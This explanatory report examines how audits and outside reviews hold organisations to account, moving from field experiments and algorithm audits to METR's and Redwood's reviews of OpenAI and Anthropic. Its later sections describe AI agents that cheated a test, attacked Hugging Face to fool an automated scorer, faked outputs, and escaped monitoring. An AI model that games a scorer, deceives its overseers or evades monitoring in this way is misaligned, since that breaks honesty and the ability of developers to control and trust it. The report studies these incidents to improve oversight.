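| Brazilian municipalities | Conviction, lost elections | Federal government | An earlier audit, with a chance of more | Public, police, prosecutors and courts |
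| Health professionals | Usually none | Varied | From once to monthly | Professional or team |

Ranking the rows cannot show which feature matters most, because the outcomes have no common unit. A 9 per cent fall in injuries is not comparable with a 9-point fall in missing money. Differences within each study are more useful.

Penalties appear to matter in all three studies of corruption or false reporting. Factories cut pollution when it was at levels the regulator punished severely, village heads stole less before an election, and Brazilian mayors feared the courts. But none of the researchers assigned penalties at random. Health professionals improved a little without penalties, so a review can have some effect even if the reviewer has no power to punish.

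Only the Gujarat experiment changed the auditors' independence, and it also changed their pay and supervision. Random assignment alone might have achieved little, because an auditor who can't lose the client but is paid less than the tests cost still has a reason to invent the results. A higher fee alone would also be a poor remedy, because the auditor could keep the extra money and write the same report.

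The evidence on whether audits need to be repeated is mixed. In Brazil, an earlier audit had about the same effect whether it had happened one electoral term ago or longer. Avis and colleagues also describe a study of Puerto Rico, where audit reports published shortly before an election reduced corruption only temporarily. Politicians in Puerto Rico could anticipate the audits, whereas Brazil used a lottery to decide who was audited. An unpredictable review may therefore be more effective than a frequent one, though two countries are too few to establish this.

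### Applying the results to AI

Expecting an audit can deter a developer from choosing to skip a safety test, or an evaluator from softening a report to keep a client. Nobody chooses a flaw they don't know about, so such flaws are more like the mismanagement in Brazil. Outside audits should therefore do more to keep AI companies honest than to rid their models of unknown faults. Inspections in California did reduce unintended injuries, but safety inspectors have long experience of what injures people at work, while reviewers of a new AI model often have to discover what to look for.

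Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, but they believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth wherever the client hires them. A developer that picks its own evaluator, and can decline to hire it again, creates the same incentives as the old system in Gujarat. Outsiders can use the researchers' simplest check, comparing the evaluator's fee with the cost of running the tests.

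#### Systems that change quickly

Unlike a road, a model may be retrained or replaced within months, so a finding about it can be out of date before anyone acts on it. The deterrent effect should last longer because it depends on what people in the organisation expect. These studies therefore apply more easily to reviews of how a company trains, contains and monitors its models than to tests of a single model.

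The Java experiment also suggests announcing a review before the work begins. Villages heard about the audit before they bought any materials. Similarly, a developer that learns before a training run that outsiders will later read the logs can still change how it conducts the run, but once the model is finished, it can change little except the documentation.

#### Standards that are still unsettled

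The engineers in Gujarat could show that an auditor was wrong because they and the auditor had measured the same pollutant in the same way, and the law set a limit. AI evaluators have no agreed unit for how deceptive a model is, so two honest evaluators may disagree. A bonus for agreeing with a second opinion would then reward each of them for guessing what the other will say.

Repeat checks are better suited to narrower claims, such as whether a sandbox blocks internet access or whether a monitor records every session. For example, a second team could confirm or refute METR's finding that one software setting removed an agent's traffic from Anthropic's monitoring. Repeating a check is easier in one respect than it was in Gujarat, where the smoke might have changed between the two visits, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model and its settings for the second team.

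When a limit is fixed, people also have an incentive to report results just below it. If a company may release any model that scores under 20 per cent on a test of dangerous abilities, a cluster of reported scores at 18 and 19 per cent would be a reason to repeat the tests.

#### Harms too rare to count

A study like the one in California needs about 1,800 injuries in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a 9 per cent fall, even if the injuries are independent of one another. AI incidents as serious as the attack on Hugging Face are far too rare for a study like that. Even if outside review halved the number of such incidents, a study would need about 50 of them at companies without review and 25 at companies with it, which is too much harm to wait for.

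Researchers could count more common events, such as agents getting past a restriction. But a company that looks harder will find more of these, so a good review may make its record look worse. Olken avoided this problem by having his own engineers measure theft the same way in every village, without relying on the auditors' findings. An AI study would need one outside team to run the same tests at reviewed and unreviewed companies, for example by counting how many errors planted on purpose each company catches and fixes.

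#### Too few developers, many users

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and more than 30 audit firms, whereas only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI and few outsiders are qualified to examine them. Random assignment makes less difference when there are only three candidates, and an evaluator who has to learn a company's systems from scratch will waste much of a short visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields where they need time to get to know the client. A longer assignment also gives auditor and client more time to become friendly, which makes repeat checks by someone else more important.

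Many companies use AI for hiring or lending, and their mistakes are frequent enough to measure. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, the authorities that enforce them could choose some of their inspections by lottery, as California does for workplaces. A year later, they could test the AI systems of the companies inspected through the lottery and of those it did not select. Apart from the testing, this would cost the authorities little, since they will not have enough inspectors to visit every company.

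## Public audits of deployed algorithms

Outsiders can often audit a deployed AI system without asking the company, by using it as a customer would. Researchers, journalists and campaigners have done this for more than a decade. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 such audits, most of which looked for discrimination or for distortion, such as search results that favour certain news outlets. Far fewer people have studied what companies did afterwards, and nobody has randomly chosen which companies to audit. The evidence on the effects of these audits is therefore weaker than it is for factories in Gujarat.

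### Gender Shades and the retest

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Their study, *Gender Shades*, used pictures of members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. Programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii made few mistakes with lighter-skinned men and many with darker-skinned women. Each company received the results in December 2017, without the other companies' names. The researchers published the results with all three names in February 2018.

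In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named, Amazon and Kairos. For each program, the table gives the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among the groups tested.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
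| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

By August 2018 the named companies also had lower error rates across all faces, at between about 0.5 and 4.4 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent for Kairos and 8.7 per cent for Amazon.

There are no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, so their improvement can't be measured directly. But Amazon probably improved less than any of the named companies, which reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 points. Amazon's rate was still 31.4 per cent, so even a 17.7-point improvement would mean it had started at about 49 per cent, roughly the error rate of tossing a coin.

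This still doesn't prove that being named made the difference. The researchers added Amazon because it was promoting its product to police, and Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so neither was a typical unnamed company. The three named companies may also have had better engineers or plans already under way. Other evidence supports an effect. IBM released a new version 66 days after the researchers sent out the results, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about six months. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and all three companies improved most for the group the auditors had singled out.

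Naming several competitors at once probably helped, because customers could compare them and no company wanted to be the last to improve. The retest was just as important. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but it had counted only the cases in which its program was more than 99 per cent confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 17 per cent.

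The companies corrected errors in the narrow task the auditors had measured, which was guessing a person's gender. A later US government study tested whether 189 face recognition programs could tell if two photographs showed the same person. Errors in this task can matter far more, because they can lead the police to identify the wrong person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

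### Which audits lead to changes

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) looked for the consequences of audits in 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and in examples of audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultancies. They conclude that only some audits lead to accountability, and that the results depend a good deal on who does the audit.

| Who carried out the audit | What followed |
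|---|---|
| Academics | Often unclear, occasionally changes to the system |
| Journalists | Regulatory action, lawsuits, changes to the system |
| Campaign groups | Successful lawsuits, suspended or abolished systems |
| Governments | Fines and new standards |
| Consultancies | Mostly unclear or unstated |

Many academics write for other academics. Only 14 per cent of papers that audited a product, model or algorithm used the word "accountability" in their abstracts, and few demanded a specific change. The British legal group Foxglove, by contrast, usually wants a particular institution to stop doing something. Birhane and colleagues credit its work with helping to overturn the algorithm that set A-level grades in England and to end the Home Office's use of an algorithm to sort visa applications.

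These comparisons cover only the consequences that became public. Campaigners publicise the cases they win, and presumably choose cases they have a chance of winning. One law firm in the survey advertises its audits as "privileged and confidential", so its clients could have repaired their systems without anyone else knowing. Birhane and colleagues had no count of failed audits outside universities, so they can't say what share of journalists' or campaigners' audits achieve anything.

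Two well-known cases show how outsiders' findings can lead to changes in a system. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the program that cropped photographs for previews often seemed to choose a white face over a Black one, and they posted their own informal tests. Twitter's researchers then tested the program properly and reported in May 2021 that it modestly favoured white people over Black people and women over men. Twitter concluded that people should decide for themselves how to crop a photograph, and its phone apps began to show ordinary photographs in full. This was a strong correction because it removed the source of the bias for those photographs. The change was also easy for Twitter to make, since its business hardly depended on cropping.

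The Dutch education agency, DUO, used a risk profile to choose which students to investigate for wrongly claiming the higher grant for those who live away from their parents. The profile included age, type of education and distance from the parents' home, but not ethnicity. In 2023 journalists contacted lawyers for accused students and reported that almost all of those lawyers' clients came from migrant families. DUO stopped using the profile, and an investigation for the government confirmed that students with a migration background had faced more checks. The education minister apologised in March 2024, and that November the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

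People discovered Twitter's fault much sooner than DUO's, which had lasted about a decade. Anyone could test the cropping program by posting a picture, whereas each Dutch student saw only the decision in their own case, so the pattern became visible only when somebody put many cases together.

### New York's law on hiring tools

Job applicants have the same difficulty as the Dutch students, because a rejected applicant can't see how a hiring program treated everyone else. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use an automated tool to make hiring or promotion decisions unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information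 about the audit and notify candidates.

The auditor has to be independent, and calculates an impact ratio for groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employers usually aim for at least 0.8, a rule of thumb from federal discrimination cases. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law relies on applicants to avoid unfair employers, and on employers to buy fairer tools in response.

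According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city also left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out data from certain periods as long as the report discloses this.

#### Who decides whether a tool is covered

In practice, the employer decides whether the city's rules cover its tool. They apply only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Outsiders can't see how the employer weights the score. If an employer gives the score a weight of 49 per cent and an interview 51 per cent, the tool is not covered unless the employer also lets the score overrule other conclusions. If another employer gives the same score 34 per cent and two other criteria 33 per cent each, the tool is covered,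 although the score has less influence.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers as job applicants would, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The remaining employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used an automated hiring tool, or may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, put the report where the students couldn't find it, or decided that publishing it was too risky. The researchers use "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the law required one.

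The real compliance rate is therefore unknown, because it depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. It would be about 23 per cent if a fifth of them did, and about 6 per cent if four-fifths did.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This may be because the tools are fair, but employers also have good reason to withhold bad results. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more. If half of all tools fell below 0.8 and their owners published nothing, the published audits would look just as good as they do now.

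The law may have had some effect on employers who published nothing. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some avoided the tools entirely, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Avoiding them removes the risk of a biased algorithm, but nobody knows whether applicants are better off, because no law requires employers to publish the selection rates of the human recruiters who screen applicants instead.

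#### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an assessment of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law during the law's first two years. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

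The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though both were available to it. It had identified the 32 companies from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) publications that listed employers with posted audits, so its review could not have caught employers that had not published one.

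If, as these figures suggest, one call in four reaches the department and its staff recognise one violation in 17, roughly 1.5 per cent of justified complaints would lead to a finding. The true rate is probably higher, because staff with a complaint know where to look and some of the 17 may not be real violations. But even at several times that rate, employers would have faced little risk of a finding, especially as hardly anyone complained.

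The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, train staff and use technical experts. It refused to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it might look into some. Although few, the refusals matter because better complaint handling does little good if applicants don't know they have something to complain about.

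According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. At a minimum, the department could have written to large employers to ask which tools they use.

#### Where the law stands now

The department has since become more active under Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* described an agency with more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm listed algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing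 laws.

More investigators could find employers who ignore the law, but they can't do much about an employer who has legally arranged to fall outside it. The city's response to a related audit is another reason for caution. McDonough (2026) reports in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* that the city had only partly carried out the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations on the city government's use of AI three years after they were made.

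### DNA software that passed its audits

An audit can follow its standard without achieving the standard's purpose. American forensic laboratories use software to analyse DNA from crime scenes, which is often a mixture from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits if the suspect contributed to the sample than if someone else did. One product, STRmix, has been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

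A laboratory has to test such software on samples like the ones it expects to handle before using it in real cases. It does this partly to set an operational range, the kinds of samples for which the results are reliable enough. A laboratory might find that the software works well with DNA from up to three people but not with four. In 2020 an American standards body published ASB 018, a standard for these tests.

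Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared five published test reports with the standard. They treat the tests as audits, although the laboratories carry them out themselves. All five could count as compliant, but all fell short of what the standard's developers wanted:

- The developers wanted laboratories to restrict the use of the software where it had failed. The reports avoided calling errors failures and set no such limits.
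- They wanted tests of the whole process, including the analyst's estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample. The reports mostly measured the software alone.
- They wanted outsiders to be able to check the work, but the reports left out details that a checker would need.

Much of this comes from the standard's wording. It asks laboratories to "address" or "consider" various matters, which a laboratory can do in a sentence without testing anything. The requirements are also separate from each other, so a laboratory can report its errors and never use them to decide which samples are too difficult.

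Five reports are too few to show how common this is, and laboratories that publish their reports may be more careful than those that don't. But the consequences are serious, because judges rely on compliance. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a federal court treated compliance with ASB 018 and another body's standards as a reason to admit the software's results.

### Audits as reassurance

Audit washing can happen without anyone lying. For example, a laboratory can truthfully tell a court that it met the standard, and the judge may take this to mean that someone has shown where the software fails.

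Passing an audit is stronger evidence that a system is sound if unsound systems rarely pass. Suppose half of all systems are sound, and every sound one passes. If 90 per cent of the unsound ones also pass, a pass raises the probability that a system is sound from 50 to only 53 per cent. If 10 per cent of them pass, the probability rises to 91 per cent. The certificate looks the same in both cases, so a buyer needs to know how many systems the auditor has failed.

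In his 1997 book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued more broadly that auditors can seldom inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's records and internal controls. Organisations respond, he argued, by producing records and controls that auditors can inspect. This reassures everyone, whether or not the work has improved, and after a scandal people tend to demand more audits instead of asking what the earlier ones achieved. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable".

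Local Law 144 fits this description fairly well. The city made fairness in hiring auditable by reducing it to a ratio of selection rates, which an auditor can calculate without checking whether the tool picks good employees or treats disabled applicants fairly. But Power's argument does not fit every audit. In Gujarat, audits became much more accurate once factories no longer chose and paid their auditors, so at least some empty audits result from bad incentives that can be changed. *Gender Shades* was not a ritual either, because its auditors were independent of the companies and tested the products directly.

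### Records that other people can use

Even a weak audit leaves a record that someone with different motives may read later. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations only because 32 companies had published their audits. Without Local Law 144, those companies would probably have published nothing, and the Comptroller would have had much less evidence that the city was reviewing them badly. The study by Jin and colleagues also depended on laboratories that had published their reports.

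Courts have used such records to protect defendants. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal judges excluded DNA results because the samples were outside the range that the laboratory had established in its own tests. If the laboratories had set no limits, like the five laboratories that Jin and colleagues studied, the judges would have had nothing to compare the samples with. A weak audit is therefore useful to others only if it contains something specific enough to check.

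Amazon shareholders also cited *Gender Shades* when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and US senators cited it in letters to federal agencies. In June 2020, during protests against racism, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and IBM left the face recognition market. The protests were probably the main reason, but critics could already point to published error rates.

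Whether a weak audit does more good than harm depends largely on whether anyone reads it critically before others rely on it. Local Law 144 makes this needlessly hard, because New York has no central register of audits and readers have to search each employer's website. Lawyers may also keep the most useful findings private. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a privileged review of their existing bias audits, so they can correct faults before the city finds them. This could well make the tools fairer, but applicants and researchers would not learn what had been wrong with them.

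A public register could also reduce null compliance. The city could require every large employer that uses hiring software to either file an audit or sign a statement explaining why the law does not cover its tool, including how much weight the employer gives the tool's score. Employers could still arrange their hiring to avoid the law, but investigators could check these statements.

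## Outside review of frontier AI developers

Outsiders usually need an invitation to examine the leading AI developers, and the developer has a large say in the terms. Anyone could test Twitter's cropping program by posting a picture, but OpenAI never released the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders could not test it. Training logs, internal monitors and forecasts of future models are just as hard to reach.

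Outside reviewers may differ in how much they can see, whether they control the scope of the review and the redactions to what they publish, and whether they can require the company to answer their findings or act on them. A reviewer can have one of these powers without the others. For example, if a reviewer can read every file but publish nothing, only the company learns the findings.

Much of the best-documented outside work comes from METR. In May 2026 it published a report on misalignment in AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and a lot of non-public information, according to The Decoder. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It then took part in a brief investigation at OpenAI and a much longer one at Anthropic.

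### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The agreement listed seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

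The agreement left out three questions METR had proposed for such investigations. These were whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators were also not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The review period excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' continuing attack on OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

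OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total. For the first two visits, it gave them about 285 transcripts of agent runs, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. This selection over-represents agents that attacked, so it is a poor guide to how agents behaved in general. On the third visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, from agents that had used the main message board.

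Wijk and colleagues checked the larger set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the set covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. If OpenAI had not invited them back a second time, they would have had to publish with less than a quarter of the transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues never got to use the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't change the model's instructions to see whether it still misbehaved, a kind of experiment that has overturned first impressions of other models. Most of their AI analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent of agents. The investigators did not catch Sol lying about the transcripts,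 but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

Even so, they corrected the usual account of the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) explains that many people had assumed the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. In fact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could convince it they had not cheated. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the motive.

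The investigators also found that agents had faked outputs in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The fakes they found were small and obvious tests, but more convincing ones could mislead anyone who reviews agents by reading transcripts.

### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics argue that these terms made the investigation independent in name only. OpenAI set the period, and the questions needed its agreement. It could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms, and it could decline to invite the investigators again. The critics say that no other industry would call this independent, and that OpenAI gets the credit for an outside investigation without the scrutiny. Some want a neutral body with the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and a law requiring an investigation when an incident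 is severe enough.

Wijk and colleagues describe the arrangement more favourably, and their short statement on the report calls the data and interviews an "excellent precedent". They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the computing credits. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers, whom they found forthcoming, and OpenAI raised their usage limits so they could go through the data faster. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. One removal they noted concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

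The critics' objection to the review's scope is stronger than their objection to the redactions. The investigators could tell readers where OpenAI had removed something important, and they wrote at length about the weaknesses of their own work. But the scope excluded the question of whether the safeguards worked, so the investigators could not have found that they failed.

The critics are also right that outside evaluators have an incentive to soften their reports. In Gujarat the incentive was money, because factories paid their auditors. METR does not need OpenAI's money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, according to its *Updates*. But it needs OpenAI's permission to enter the building, and an evaluator who fears losing access has much the same reason to soften a report as one who fears losing a fee. Wijk and colleagues accepted some of OpenAI's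 suggestions on emphasis and tone, where readers would find softening hardest to detect. Nothing they published suggests that they changed a conclusion to satisfy OpenAI.

No particular repair at OpenAI can be traced to METR and Redwood's report. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. OpenAI also changed its monitoring and containment, but repairs were outside the scope of METR and Redwood's work, and the company was conducting its own investigation with other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike.

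OpenAI later let outsiders examine some of its safeguards. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. The August investigation may have made the exercise easier to arrange, or the two may be unrelated.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had far more time at Anthropic, where it examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. If it is, each generation of models helps build the next one sooner, which leaves less time to test and contain them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, which is seven or eight times the work three people can do in six days.

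The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure depends a good deal on the method:

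| Method | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Readers cannot check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern.

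METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The public therefore knows METR's conclusion and that much of the support for it is missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report. He wants Congress, which unlike METR can compel disclosure, to subpoena the full version.

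Anthropic had even more control over a smaller review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto publication. It did not veto the review or redact any of it, and METR expects different terms in future.

Published reviews are hard to interpret if companies can veto publication and nobody reveals when they do. Suppose reviewers write ten reports, five favourable and five critical, and companies suppress three of the critical ones. Readers will see five favourable reports and two critical ones, and conclude that the companies are doing better than they are. METR's reviews of Anthropic do include sharp criticism. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the risks of automated research. One reason was that Anthropic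 had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

### The August risk report

In November, alongside its assessment, METR published a review of what Anthropic's August risk report said about automated research. The review centred on a threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version in force since July, Anthropic meets the threshold if it finds that its models are improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. A substantial part of the doubling must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more staff or computing power, and the acceleration must seem likely to keep growing. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

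In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. It thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, but considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

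The public wording was literally true, but it made a close call look like a clear pass. Nobody can measure this quantity precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public learned about the difference only because an outsider had read both versions, so this review had at least one definite result.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. She works at METR but did not take part in the project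 or see the redacted evidence.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in its filings for a public share offering that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 29 October | METR finishes its work at Anthropic |
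| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has happened before, and says it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold |

Anthropic said that its decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The decision was not based on what the company had observed from its current models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model.

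The dates don't show that METR's work caused the announcement. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, warned investors that the threshold was close before METR published anything. But Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment, so it presumably knew the conclusions before 5 November. It was also assessing the same data itself, and companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose such information.

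Outsiders cannot check the decision either. It rests on forecasts, and METR lists forecasts about future models among the evidence Anthropic would not let it discuss. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

The announcement did not lead Anthropic to stop anything, and the company said it was evaluating the implications. For a developer at the threshold, its policy includes plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for threats from people and AI systems, do more security research, and assess models for misalignment more systematically. The policy also includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

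Anthropic's reason deserves serious consideration. If the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, which could make the world less safe. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all accept it, none will stop.

The company also sets its own rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changes to the policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic also changed the dates that risk reports cover and the rules on redaction and on reviewing the reports. So it revised the research threshold only months before announcing that it had met it.

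AI companies need to revise their policies sometimes, because rules written for the models of 2024 may make little sense for those of 2026. METR's criticism in May was partly that Anthropic's argument failed to account for how much AI might accelerate research at an earlier stage. A company could not correct a mistake like that if it could never change its policy. But it is hard to tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens the policy, and the company has a strong interest in describing every change as a correction.

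If a company can rewrite a rule, the rule restrains it only while obeying costs less than rewriting. In the earlier example, a pause cost $0.5 million a day. If rewriting the rule would cost $2 million in lost trust, the company has a financial reason to obey for up to four days. A two-week pause would cost $7 million, so a company that considered only its own finances would rewrite the rule.

Companies can rewrite their safety policies most easily when nobody notices. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), broadcast in July, reported that an outside review found the leading companies had "quietly" backed away from some safety protocols. Companies could make quiet changes harder by publishing every old version of a policy with the changes marked and explained. They could also wait, say, six months before putting any change that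 weakens a rule into effect. A company would then have to judge its next model by the rules it had before it knew the test results.

### What California and the EU add

California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It requires large developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A California State Assembly document on the bill defines such a risk as a serious chance that a model will contribute to killing or badly injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

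Developers generally have 15 days to tell the state about an incident in which unauthorised access or loss of control causes harm, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Fortune (2026). The definitions of reportable incidents leave gaps. The law firm O'Melveny lists one type as unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that results in death or injury. Under that heading, a developer would not have to report the theft of a dangerous model until someone was hurt.

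The state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and equals the cost of two days of delay in the pause example. The embarrassment of a public case probably has more effect than the fine. The law does not require an outside audit.

The European Union's penalties are heavier. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it gain a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to the code's safety chapter promise to write a risk framework, report on their most capable models to the European Commission's AI Office, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They also promise to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate these models. They may skip the outside evaluation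 if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one.

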